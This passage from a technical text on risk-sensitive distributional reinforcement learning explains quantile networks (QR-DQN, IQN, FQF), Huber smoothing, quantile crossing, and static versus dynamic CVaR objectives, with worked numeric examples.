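|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (level 0.25) | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
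| 10 (level 0.75) | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

The lower estimate falls and the upper one rises, so the predicted distribution widens, as it should.

The quantile level in ρ is the estimate's, not the target's. If a programmer attaches it to the wrong index, both average pushes in the table become zero and the distribution stops widening. With any number of quantiles, all the estimates then share one loss, which is minimized at the median of the targets. The agent may still play reasonably well, since a median is often close to a mean, but a distortion will have no effect because the estimates have no spread to reweight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text with PyTorch code, uses the correct indices, summing over the estimates and averaging over the targets.

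### One IQN update

QR-DQN has a separate output for every level. IQN has one output per action and takes the level as an input, so a designer can ask for the quantile at 0.013 without having planned for it. The network computes

Z_τ(s, a) = f(ψ(s) ⊙ φ(τ))ₐ

Here ψ(s) is the list of features that the convolutional layers extract from the screen, and φ(τ) is a list of the same length computed from the level. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and f is the rest of the DQN network, with one output for each action. Dabney and colleagues chose multiplication because f has only one hidden layer. If the level were appended to the features as an extra input, it would have little opportunity to interact with them.

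Entry j of φ(τ) is

φⱼ(τ) = max(0, Σᵢ cos(πiτ)wᵢⱼ + bⱼ), for i = 0 to 63

where w and b are learned weights. The 64 cosines turn a single number into a set of waves, from a constant to one that goes through 31.5 cycles between τ = 0 and τ = 1. This lets the network respond differently to nearby levels. In early experiments, a plain linear function of τ did not perform well.

An IQN update uses three separate sets of random levels:

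1. Draw a batch of transitions, as before.
2. Draw K levels uniformly, pass each through the sampling map β, and let a* be the action in s′ with the highest average over the target network's values at those levels.
3. Draw N levels τᵢ for the estimates and, independently, N′ levels τ′ⱼ for the targets, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the targets yⱼ = r + γZ̄(s′, a*) at the levels τ′ⱼ, where Z̄ is the target network.
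5. Compute the errors uᵢⱼ = yⱼ − Z(s, a), with Z at the levels τᵢ.
6. Minimize (1/N′) Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(uᵢⱼ), with τᵢ in ρ.

To act, the agent scores actions in its current state as in step 2, using the online network and K = 32, but occasionally takes a random action to explore. The distortion β is applied only when choosing actions. The levels in step 3 stay uniform even for a very cautious agent, so the network learns the entire return distribution of the agent's policy.

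In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 for both N and N′ on six Atari games. More samples sped up early learning, but eight of each gave most of the long-term benefit. Across all 57 games, IQN reached a median score of 218 per cent, compared with 193 per cent for QR-DQN, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

### The Huber threshold

In practice, neither agent uses the loss exactly as above. Its slope jumps at zero, so an estimate that is almost right gets as strong a push as one that is far off. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hinder a neural network, and replaced the absolute error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold κ and linear beyond it:

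L_κ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise

QR-DQN and IQN both multiply the Huber loss by τ or 1 − τ, depending on the sign of the error. The IQN paper also divides the loss by the Huber threshold κ, which makes no difference at the usual κ = 1 but keeps the slope for large errors the same when κ changes.

The smoothing changes which statistic the agent learns. As κ goes to zero, the value that minimizes the loss approaches the quantile. If κ is larger than every error, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and the value that minimizes it is the expectile. For a κ in between, the learned value is a hybrid of the two. The expectile at level τ is the point where τ times the total distance to the returns above it equals 1 − τ times the total distance to those below, while the quantile uses the number of returns in place of total distance. At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean and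 the quantile is the median.

The gamble from the previous section, with equally likely returns of −10, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, shows how large the effect can be. Its quantile at level 0.05 is −10. These are the values that minimize the loss at that level:

| Threshold κ | Learned value at level 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 1 | −9.53 |
| 10 | −5.35 |
| 14 or more | −4.79 |

The usual κ = 1 does little harm here. But if the designer divides all rewards by 10 to stabilize training and leaves κ at 1, this is equivalent to using κ = 10 in the original units, and the estimated loss from the disaster is 5.35 instead of 10. A CVaR(0.1) agent with ten quantiles uses only this estimate, so it would choose the gamble over a certain loss of 7, even though it should prefer the certain loss. Changing the units of reward can therefore change how an agent ranks actions if it computes distorted expectations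 from Huber-trained estimates, although the ranking under the true distorted expectations stays the same.

*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) also objects that the Huber loss may have no unique minimum. For example, when returns of −1 and 1 are equally likely, τ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, every estimate from −0.5 to 0.5 minimizes the loss. The objection is correct, but it is a weak reason to prefer the plain quantile loss, which every estimate from −1 to 1 minimizes in the same example.

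The evidence that smoothing helps is thin. QR-DQN's median score on the 57 games was 199 per cent with κ = 0 and 211 per cent with κ = 1. That 12-point gap is smaller than the gap between the QR-DQN paper's 211 per cent and the 193 per cent that the IQN paper reports for QR-DQN. Most developers have nevertheless kept κ at 1. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) lists six distributional methods that fix it at 1 without examining its effect, and the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also defaults to 1.

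Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, found that ordinary DQN did much better with a squared loss than with the Huber loss on all the small tasks they tested. This result does not justify raising κ in a risk-sensitive agent, because DQN estimates only a mean, which is what minimizing a squared loss gives, whereas in QR-DQN a squared loss would turn every quantile into an expectile. A designer who needs the tail quantiles should set κ to zero, or at least keep it small relative to the spread of returns, and check whether training remains stable.

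### Crossing quantiles

The value at level 0.2 should never be lower than the value at level 0.1, but neither QR-DQN nor IQN enforces this. *Non-crossing quantile regression for deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Wang and Feng, 2020) attributes the resulting crossings to fitting each level separately, and finds that they are worst early in training, when the agent has seen little data.

The order of the quantile estimates affects a distortion risk measure but not the mean. The volatile action in the first section has quantiles −10, 5, 10, 15 and 30. If the network outputs the two lowest in the wrong order, the mean is still 10, but CVaR(0.2) rises from −10 to 5, and the worse-of-two-draws score rises from 2.8 to 4.0. A concave distortion gives its largest weights to the lowest levels, so the score is lowest when the values are in order, and any crossing can only make a cautious agent more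 optimistic.

Sorting the values before applying the weights removes the error caused by out-of-order estimates and takes almost no extra computation. It cannot increase the average distance to the true quantiles, because those are in order too. With IQN, a CVaR agent that draws levels only between 0 and α misses any low value that the network has misplaced above α. Evaluating a grid over all levels, sorting the values, and then applying the weights is safer.

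Zhou and colleagues instead build the order of the quantiles into the network. For each action, their version of QR-DQN first produces N positive numbers that sum to 1, so their running totals always increase. The network then multiplies these totals by a non-negative scale and adds a shift, both of which it learns for each state and action. This gives N ordered quantiles that can have any location and range.

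Early in training, standard QR-DQN could not distinguish between two actions in a Breakout frame with the ball just above the left end of the bat, and the actions' quantile curves crossed severely. The version with ordered quantiles settled on a consistent choice after a few iterations. The agent compared the actions by their means, so crossing cannot have directly caused the failure. The ordering constraint probably helps by ruling out many bad estimates, which also improves the mean.

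On the full set of Atari games, the ordered network beat QR-DQN in both mean and median score. Both agents used an exploration bonus based on the spread of the upper quantiles, which crossing distorts directly, so the gain may be smaller without the bonus. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes an unresolved concern about how accurately the baseline results were reproduced, but calls the head-to-head comparison fair. Neither the scores nor the review shows whether the lower-tail estimates became more accurate.

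An ordered network can also take less computation to train. With 200 quantiles, the loss compares 40,000 pairs for each transition. Lhéritier and Bondoux (2021), in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the squared Cramér distance, which is the integral of the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. They prove that its gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the plain quantile loss when the quantiles are in order. For N quantiles, they compute the distance by sorting, which takes time proportional to N log N instead of N². The result applies to fixed quantile levels, as in QR-DQN.

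According to Lhéritier and Bondoux, crossing is less of a problem for agents that sample their quantile levels, such as IQN. It can still occur, and later designs guarantee that the whole quantile function is non-decreasing. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) combines such a network with a new exploration method and reports gains on Atari, especially in games where rewards are hard to find. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) enforces the order with non-negative activation functions and develops a theory of the estimation error.

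### Learning the levels

QR-DQN fixes its quantile levels and IQN draws them at random. FQF, introduced by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, learns them. It approximates the quantile function by a staircase with N steps. One network outputs the boundaries τᵢ between the steps, and a second, IQN-style network outputs the height of each step, which is the quantile at the midpoint between the step's boundaries.

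The second network tries to minimize the area between the staircase and the quantile function. The derivative of this area with respect to a boundary is

2F⁻¹(τᵢ) − F⁻¹(τ̂ᵢ) − F⁻¹(τ̂ᵢ₋₁)

where τ̂ᵢ₋₁ and τ̂ᵢ are the midpoints of the steps below and above the boundary. The derivative is zero when the quantile at the boundary lies halfway between the heights of the two steps. If the steps have heights 0 and 10 and the quantile at the boundary is 8, the derivative is 6. The boundary then moves down, giving more room to the upper step, which fits better there.

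With 32 levels, FQF reached a median of 272 per cent on 55 Atari games, against 218 per cent for IQN, and trained about 20 per cent more slowly. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning the levels. They start evenly spaced, and the second network's learning rate is 20,000 times smaller than the first's. The levels did move in the game that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, shifting whenever an enemy appeared behind the player's character. But FQF also replaces IQN's random levels with deterministic ones, and Yang and colleagues did not compare it with an agent whose levels stay evenly spaced. In a test on six games, FQF's lead over IQN was more than a third with 8 or 32 levels and 8 per cent with 64.

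FQF spaces its levels to fit the whole distribution, which may not suit the objective. A CVaR(0.1) agent needs only levels up to 0.1, but FQF will put most of its levels above 0.1 if the quantile function varies more there. The steps also have unequal widths, so a risk-sensitive version must give each one the weight h(τᵢ₊₁) − h(τᵢ). FQF doesn't prevent quantile crossing, and Yang and colleagues observed it in their own trained network.

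### Quantile agents in 2025 and 2026

The original QR-DQN and IQN designs are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents QR-DQN's loss in its 2018 form, and the robot navigation agent of Zhang, Chang and colleagues from 2026 builds on IQN. But replacing another distributional method with quantiles does not reliably improve average performance. Obando-Ceron and Castro tried this in Rainbow, an agent that combines C51 with several other improvements to DQN. The quantile versions did worse on four classic control tasks and mostly better on five miniature Atari games.

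Some recent work replaces the quantile network with flow matching, a technique from image generation. The network learns to turn random noise into a sampled return in small steps. An agent can apply a distortion by drawing many samples, sorting them and weighting them like quantiles. Sorting prevents quantile crossing, but each sample takes several passes through the network. FlowIQN, a 2026 method, pairs noise and returns by their quantiles.

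Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find in *Value Forcing* that earlier flow methods often collapse to a single predicted value where the true returns vary. This would be worse for a cautious agent than for a risk-neutral one, because every distortion risk measure of a single value equals that value. Their method trains the network at every stage between noise and return, and they report more accurate distributions and better policies on 26 tasks in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. These policies maximize the mean return, so the experiments don't show how the method would perform under a distorted objective.

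## Deciding where the distortion acts and which objective results

An agent makes many decisions in an episode and can apply a distortion at several points. There are four main options:

- Distort only when acting. The agent trains like the original QR-DQN, with the mean choosing the action a* in the training target, and uses the distorted expectation only to pick its actual actions.
- Distort in the training target as well, as IQN does. In every state, the agent takes the action with the best distorted expectation of the return from there on. This is Markov action selection, because it depends only on the current state and ignores rewards already collected.
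- Apply the risk measure afresh at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. The result is a dynamic objective.
- Apply the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode seen from its start. This is the static objective, and the agent usually needs some memory of its past rewards to optimize it.

Static CVaR is CVaR_α of the total discounted return. Dynamic CVaR comes from the recursion

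D(s, a) = CVaR_α[R + γ D(S′, π(S′))]

where π is the policy and the only randomness inside the brackets is that of the reward R and the next state S′. D is a single number for each state and action.

Static and dynamic CVaR can differ widely. In an undiscounted game of ten steps, each of which independently pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, the static CVaR(0.25) is about 5.2, the average total in the worst quarter of games. The dynamic CVaR(0.25) is 0, because the worst quarter of outcomes at each step pays nothing and the recursion adds up these ten zeros. Only about six games in a million pay 0 in total.

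Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a game has a 0.2 probability of ending at once with a payoff of 0. Otherwise it continues to a second step, which pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. The game pays 0 in 36 per cent of cases, so its static CVaR(0.25) is 0. Its dynamic CVaR(0.25) is 0.2 at the second step and 0.04 at the start, so an agent maximising dynamic CVaR would prefer this game to a guaranteed 0.01.

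### What Markov action selection optimizes

Lim and Malik prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that Markov action selection for CVaR generally reaches neither the static nor the dynamic optimum. One of their counterexamples has two steps, no discounting, and CVaR(0.25) as the objective. The first step pays 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between another gamble with the same odds and a certain 0.01.

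At the second step the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.4, so its worst quarter is all zeros and its CVaR is 0. Markov selection therefore takes the certain 0.01. The episode then returns 0.01 or 1.01, and its CVaR is 0.01. If the agent gambles instead, the episode returns 0 only when both steps pay 0, which has probability 0.16. The remaining 0.09 of the worst quarter comes from episodes that return 1, so the CVaR is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. No policy does better, even one that reacts to the first reward.

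An agent that distorts only when acting also ends up with 0.01, and its predictions are wrong. During training, the second action is chosen by its mean, so the gamble is selected because its mean of 0.6 is higher than 0.01. The network therefore predicts a CVaR of 0.36 at the start, for a policy that the agent will not follow. With IQN's target, the prediction is 0.01, which is correct. Distorting only at action time lets a designer try many distortions on one trained network, but the predicted tail values are then a poor guide to how the agent will perform.

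The certain 0.01 is also optimal under the dynamic objective in this problem, so Markov selection reaches the dynamic optimum. Lim and Malik use a second example to show that it can miss that optimum too. The agent chooses at the start between a certain 0.01 and a gamble. With probability 0.6 the gamble leads to a certain 1, and with probability 0.4 it leads to a second gamble, which pays 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1. The dynamic value of the second gamble is 0, so the first gamble is worth 0 with probability 0.4 and its dynamic value is also 0. A dynamic agent therefore takes the 0.01. An agent using Markov selection computes the CVaR from the full return distribution, in which 0 has a probability of only 0.16. It gets 0.36 and takes the gamble.

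An example in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* shows how poorly Markov selection can perform. The agent faces the same decision twice. It can accept a certain −5, or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Under CVaR(0.1), the gamble scores −10 at the second decision, so the agent accepts −5. At the first decision, gambling and then accepting −5 scores −15, while accepting −5 twice scores −10, so the agent accepts −5 both times and is certain to lose 10.

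Gambling twice returns 200, 90 or −20 with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Its CVaR(0.1) is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. The paper prints 7.9 because it leaves out the division by 0.1. An agent designed to protect its worst tenth of episodes lowers the average return of those episodes by 89 points.

Markov selection remains popular because it requires only a small change to a risk-neutral agent. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, call it the iterative approach and note that most risk-sensitive methods for learning from a fixed dataset use it.

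### Replacing the distortion with a threshold

Giving the agent the sum of its past rewards as an extra input does not fix this on its own, because past rewards add the same constant to every outcome, which never changes how a distortion ranks actions. Suppose the first step of Lim and Malik's two-step problem gives a reward of 1. The gamble then makes the total 1 or 2, and the safe option makes it 1.01. CVaR(0.25) is still higher for the safe option, at 1.01 compared with 1 for the gamble.

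The agent also needs a different criterion, which comes from another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[max(s − Z, 0)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold s, and the best s is the α-quantile of Z. For the policy that gambles, the best threshold is 1. The return falls short of it by 1 with probability 0.16, which gives 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, as before.

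Once s is fixed, the agent only has to minimize the expected amount by which its return falls below s. This is an expected-utility problem, with a utility that rises up to s and is flat beyond it, so the agent no longer reverses its plans mid-episode. It does have to keep track of how far it is from the threshold. After a reward r, the return from the next state on must reach (s − r)/γ. With a threshold of 10, a reward of 2.8 and γ = 0.9, the new threshold is 8.

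In the two-step problem, the agent starts with a threshold of 1. If the first reward is 0, the threshold stays at 1 and the agent gambles, because the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.4, compared with 0.99 for the safe option. If the first reward is 1, the threshold drops to 0 and neither option can fall short, so the agent can choose the one with the higher mean. This leaves CVaR at 0.36 but gives an average return of 1.2, compared with about 0.85 if the agent takes the safe option after a good start.

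Bäuerle and Ott turned this idea into a method in 2011. As Lim and Malik describe it, the designer fixes a starting threshold and solves the problem with the current threshold added to the state. The α-quantile of the resulting return becomes the next starting threshold, and the procedure repeats until the starting threshold stops changing.

The alternation can get stuck, however. Suppose it begins with the policy that always takes the certain 0.01. The 0.25-quantile of that policy's return is 0.01, and the policy has no shortfall at that threshold, so it counts as optimal and the procedure stops at a CVaR of 0.01. It is safer to solve the problem for many starting thresholds and keep the solution with the highest value of s minus 1/α times the expected shortfall.

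Lim and Malik object that an agent may have to experience the same transition many times under different thresholds. This is less of a problem for agents like QR-DQN that store and reuse transitions. The threshold does not affect the environment, so the agent can relabel a stored transition with any threshold.

### Lim and Malik's algorithm

Lim and Malik avoid the enlarged state. Their network has the same inputs and outputs as QR-DQN, and the agent tracks the threshold outside it:

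1. At the start of an episode, take the action with the highest CVaR and set s to the α-quantile of its predicted return.
2. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
3. In the new state, take the action with the smallest average of max(s − θᵢ, 0) over its quantiles θᵢ.

During training, the agent stores the current threshold with each transition. The target uses the action a* with the smallest expected shortfall below (s − r)/γ in the next state. The targets r + γθ̄ⱼ and the quantile loss stay the same, so an existing QR-DQN or IQN program needs few changes.

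A network that doesn't take the threshold as input stores only one return distribution for each state and action, so it cannot represent a policy whose action in a given state depends on past rewards. The static optimum often requires such a policy. Lim and Malik's theory therefore assumes a unique optimal policy that depends only on the state. Under this assumption and some further conditions on the thresholds, that policy's return distributions are a fixed point of the new update, meaning that the update leaves correct estimates unchanged.

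Whether the estimates converge to the right solution from an arbitrary start is an open question, and they can settle on a wrong one. In the two-step problem, if the initial estimates reflect the policy that takes the certain 0.01, the starting threshold is 0.01 and the update reproduces the same policy. Lim and Malik also point out that stored thresholds become outdated as the policy changes. But they saw the method converge on simple problems with known answers, in some cases to policies that depend on past rewards.

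In Lim and Malik's first experiment, the agent chooses three times in a row between a volatile reward, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steady one, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Both rewards are normally distributed, and γ is 0.9. Lim and Malik report that the best policy that ignores past rewards always takes the volatile reward when α is above about 0.63 and always takes the steady one when α is below that.

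At α = 0.7, for example, choosing the volatile reward at all three decisions gives a CVaR of 1.93, while always choosing the steady one gives 1.86. But at the last decision alone, the volatile reward has a CVaR of 0.50 and the steady one 0.60. Markov selection therefore chooses the steady reward there and, working backwards, at the other two decisions as well.

Lim and Malik's agent beat Markov selection at every level they tested, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. At the lower levels, Markov selection should already find the best policy that ignores past rewards, so any real advantage there has to come from reacting to those rewards.

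The second experiment concerns American put options, which let the holder sell a stock at a fixed price on any day up to a deadline. Each day, the agent sees the stock price and how many of the 100 days remain, then decides whether to exercise the option or hold it. Lim and Malik fitted a random-walk model to the 2005 to 2015 prices of ten large US stocks and trained three policies for each stock and CVaR level on simulated prices. They tested each policy on 1,000 simulated episodes and on ten episodes of real prices from 2016 to 2019.

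Lim and Malik's method had a higher CVaR than Markov selection on both simulated and real prices, with the largest gap at low α, where a risk-neutral agent did badly. The task suits the theory well because the only reward comes when the agent exercises the option. Until then the threshold grows by a factor of 1/γ per day, so it depends only on the number of days left, and the best policy needs no other memory. The real-price test is small. At α = 0.2, CVaR is computed from the worst two of ten episodes, although the results are averaged over ten stocks and three policies.

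The third experiment uses the Atari game Asterix, with IQN's network, γ = 0.99 and CVaR(0.25). After 30 million training steps, Lim and Malik played 100 episodes with each of three separately trained agents per method. Their method produced more concentrated returns than the other two and a better CVaR overall. Markov selection did worse than the risk-neutral agent in both mean and CVaR(0.25), the measure it was meant to improve. The experiment covers one game at an early stage of training, and Lim and Malik say that longer training may change the outcome. The result may still help explain why the risk-averse agents in IQN's own Atari experiment did not always behave as expected.

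### Making the threshold part of the state

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) goes back to the enlarged state and learns a full return distribution for each combination of state and threshold. It uses the negative of the threshold, called the stock. The stock starts at a value c₀ chosen by the designer and changes from c to (c + r)/γ after a reward r. The objective is a function of the distribution of x, the sum of c₀ and the return. For CVaR, it is the mean of min(x, 0), the negative of the expected shortfall.

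The method generalizes value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy by repeated Bellman updates. At each update, it picks the action with the best objective value for each pair of state and stock. This provably works for any episode of limited length if the objective meets two conditions.

The first condition, which concerns mixtures, is that if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain at least as good when the starting point is random. CVaR does not meet this condition. In Lim and Malik's two-step problem, the guaranteed 0.01 has the better CVaR after either first reward, yet the policy that always takes it has the worse CVaR when the first reward is random. Expected utilities always meet the condition, which is why the method needs the shortfall version of CVaR. The second condition is that multiplying all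 outcomes by γ must not reverse a preference. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that unless both conditions hold, even an agent that knows the optimal return distributions can choose badly.

For discounted episodes of unlimited length, they also require that small changes in the distribution cause only proportionally small changes in the objective. They don't know whether this is necessary, but they give an example of what can go wrong without it. An agent can end the episode with a reward of 1 or wait and get nothing, and its objective is the probability of a return above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent eventually collects the reward, so it may wait forever. Expected shortfall meets the requirement, and its error shrinks by a factor of γ with each update.

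The agent learns to act for every stock at once, so the designer can compare starting thresholds after training. This avoids the point where the alternating procedure gets stuck. Ávila Pires and colleagues also combine the stock with QR-DQN in an agent called DηN. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained DηN agent could reach various specified final scores when they changed its starting stock. However, the theorems assume exact return distributions, and a neural network only estimates them.

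### Static objectives beyond CVaR

A single threshold is enough for CVaR but not for most other distortions, including Wang and Pow. Each of the CVaRs that make up a concave distortion has its own threshold. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) presents QR-SRM, an algorithm that handles the whole family of concave distortions (SRM stands for spectral risk measure).

The algorithm builds a concave, piecewise-linear utility function from the quantiles of the return from the start state. The function's slope decreases at each quantile by the drop in the distortion's weight there. For CVaR, the slope changes only at the α-quantile. The agent then learns to maximize the expected utility of the whole episode's return. Its network also takes as input the discounted sum of rewards so far and the discount factor for the next reward. After training, the algorithm rebuilds the utility function from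 the new quantiles and repeats the process.

Moghimi and Ku prove that the value of the objective never falls from one round to the next if each round finds the best policy for its utility function, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy overall. For CVaR, which is a special case, their method can get stuck at 0.01 in the two-step problem, as Bäuerle and Ott's alternation can. Moghimi and Ku considered searching over all the thresholds instead but judged that so many thresholds would require too much computation.

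In a simulated market where prices drift back to an average, agents trained for CVaR(0.5) reached a CVaR(0.5) of 0.27 with QR-SRM and 0.14 with Markov selection. When agents were trained for CVaR(0.2), Markov selection did slightly better on that measure (−0.17 against −0.21) but earned less on average (0.40 against 0.56).

The results in a version of the Lunar Lander game with random wind are much noisier. Among agents trained on CVaR(0.5), QR-SRM scored 4.1 on that measure and Markov selection scored −1.3, but the standard deviations across training runs were 13 and 29. QR-SRM trained for the plain mean scored 10.2 on the same measure, higher than both. Moghimi and Ku suggest that agents trained on CVaR learn poorly because the objective ignores successful episodes. Training on an equal mix of the mean and CVaR(0.2) improved both CVaR(0.2) and CVaR(0.5), with little loss in average return.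 This gives designers who want good tail performance a reason to try such a mix before pure CVaR.

A static agent's attitude to risk changes during the episode, and Moghimi and Ku give a formula for the change. For the policy that always gambles in Lim and Malik's two-step problem, the CVaR level starts at 0.25 and becomes 0.51 if the first reward is 0, or 0.075 if it is 1. The levels differ because the agent has to consider every outcome in the worst quarter of all episodes, which includes about half of the outcomes still possible after a reward of 0 but only a few of those possible after a reward of 1.

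In this sense, the agent becomes more cautious after good luck, as Moghimi and Ku put it in their actor-critic paper. Lim and Malik write that an agent that has already collected a lot can take more risks. Both are correct, because an agent that is ahead guards only against the rare outcomes that would still take it below its original threshold and accepts any risk above that. The changing levels help explain a finished policy, but Moghimi and Ku warn against using them to find one, because Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier algorithms that do this can miss the optimum.

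*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* proposes Trajectory Q-Learning, which applies to any distortion and needs no utility function. The algorithm predicts the return of the whole episode from the history of states and actions. That history excludes rewards, so past rewards remain random in the prediction. In the example with two decisions, an agent that has gambled once can gamble again, for a total of 200, 90 or −20, or accept −5, for a total of 95 or −15. Gambling again scores 79 and accepting scores −15, so the agent gambles again.

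The paper proves that choosing actions this way improves a policy until it is optimal, although value iteration from arbitrary estimates may not converge. The analysis mainly covers environments in which each action leads to a known next state. This restriction matters because if a win and a loss in the first gamble led to different states, the history would show which one had happened. Past rewards would then be a constant again, and the agent would accept −5 in both cases, as under Markov selection.

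In a small grid world designed to test CVaR, each move has a reward of −2, some squares always give 20, and others give 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. IQN learned to go to the squares that always give 20, Lim and Malik's method did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning found the best route. In a car-control task with random penalties, Trajectory Q-Learning clearly outperformed Markov selection when the penalties were large, but not when they were small.

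### Discounting in long episodes

Static objectives can stop penalising losses late in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a loss at step 500 is discounted to 0.7 per cent of its size. If a CVaR agent has by then collected one discounted unit more than its threshold, and future rewards can only lower its return, it can lose about 150 undiscounted units from then on without affecting its objective. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) confirms that pure CVaR can become indifferent between all return distributions once the stock is large enough.

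They prove that smooth, strictly increasing utilities have a milder effect, with the agent's choices approaching those of a risk-neutral agent. For entropic risk, which uses an exponential utility with risk aversion β, they also bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after a given step. The bound is βΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from that step on. With β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss from switching after 500 steps is at most 0.054. This makes the problem easier to compute, but a designer who cares about step 500 as much as step 1 should not expect a discounted static objective to reflect that.

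Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock to other kinds of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, where the weight after t steps is 1/(1 + kt). If k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces it by only about 9 per cent. The best action can therefore depend on the time since the start of the episode, so the agent must track that time as well as the stock. They prove that, for episodes of known length, working backwards from the last step gives the optimal policy. The guarantee doesn't extend directly to unlimited episodes, because later steps are hardly discounted and the updates may not converge.

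On 50 Atari games with hyperbolic discounting, their agent beat a version that measures delays anew at every step in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. That comparison tests how the agents handle time and provides no evidence about the lower tails of their returns.

### The case for a dynamic objective

The main theoretical argument for a dynamic objective is consistency over time. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, explain the idea by asking whether new information can reverse an agent's judgment of which of two outcomes is riskier. Under a nested risk measure it can't, so the agent never makes a plan that it will later prefer to abandon.

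A dynamic objective is also easier to compute. Lim and Malik cite a result by Ruszczyński that some policy depending only on the current state is optimal for dynamic CVaR, and the update converges at rate γ, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent needs no threshold, stock or clock. (Policies that choose at random can matter in some formulations. Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin (2023), in *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that they may outperform deterministic ones under the nested measures they study.)

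QR-DQN needs only a small change to optimize a dynamic objective. The modified version replaces the N targets, one for each quantile of the next state, with the single target r + γρ, where ρ is the distorted expectation of the best next action. The network then learns the distribution of this target over the random reward and next state, and the distorted expectation of that distribution is the dynamic value D. The learned quantiles no longer describe the return, so they don't give the chance of a bad episode.

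The choice between a static and a dynamic objective also depends on what the agent is for. A static CVaR agent that has done so badly that it can no longer reach its threshold becomes risk-neutral, because every outcome now falls short and minimizing the average shortfall is the same as maximizing the mean return. This may be what the designer wants for an investment fund judged on its year-end result. But a delivery robot that damaged a shelf in the morning should not be less careful around people in the afternoon. A dynamic objective keeps the same level of caution whatever has happened before.

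The level of dynamic CVaR, however, is hard to interpret. In the ten-step game, the mean return is 7, dynamic CVaR(0.25) is 0 and dynamic CVaR(0.9) is 6.7, and neither value corresponds to a particular share of bad games. The level also depends on how often the agent acts, since splitting the same task into more steps applies the risk measure more often. A designer would have to tune the level by looking at the finished policy's returns.

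A static objective needs an episode that ends, so it is hard to apply to agents that run indefinitely. Rojas and Lee argue that nested measures don't suit these agents either when the environment changes, because time consistency prevents new observations from changing which outcome counts as riskier.

Markov selection is the hardest option to justify on principle because it generally optimizes neither objective. Its simplicity still makes it a reasonable baseline, but a designer who uses it should measure the CVaR of whole episodes and compare it with a risk-neutral agent's.

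| Choice | Objective | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distort only when acting | No consistent objective; each choice assumes risk-neutral behaviour afterwards | Predicted returns belong to a different policy |
| Markov selection, as in IQN | In general neither static nor dynamic | Can be far from both optima |
| Risk measure nested at every step | Dynamic | Level hard to interpret, often very cautious; quantiles no longer describe the return |
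| Threshold tracked outside the network (Lim and Malik) | Static CVaR, if the best policy depends only on the state | Convergence unproven; stored thresholds go out of date |
| Stock as a network input (Ávila Pires and colleagues) | Static CVaR and many expected utilities | Larger state; search over starting stocks |
| Past reward and discount as inputs (Moghimi and Ku) | Static version of any concave distortion with bounded weights | Two extra inputs, repeated rounds of training; can get stuck below the optimum |
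| Trajectory Q-Learning | Static version of any distortion, if transitions are deterministic | Network must process the history; agent cannot react to past rewards |

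## How risk-averse and risk-seeking agents behave

### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a robot has to get past a cliff. It can take a short route along the edge, with a reward of −12, or a long route well away from the edge, with a reward of −16. It receives this reward when it sets off. On each of the ten moves along the edge, it falls with probability p. A fall adds a reward of −100 and ends the episode. There is no discounting.

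The chance of falling at some point is q = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Falls are the worst outcomes, so their total weight is h(q), and the short route scores −12 − 100h(q). The robot therefore switches to the long route once h(q) exceeds 0.04. The table shows where that happens for five agents. The last column shows the results when the distortion is applied separately at every move, as in a dynamic objective.

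| Agent | Highest acceptable chance of a fall | Slip probability at the switch | The same, distorting at every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang(1.5), seeking | 40% | 5.0% | 12.6% |
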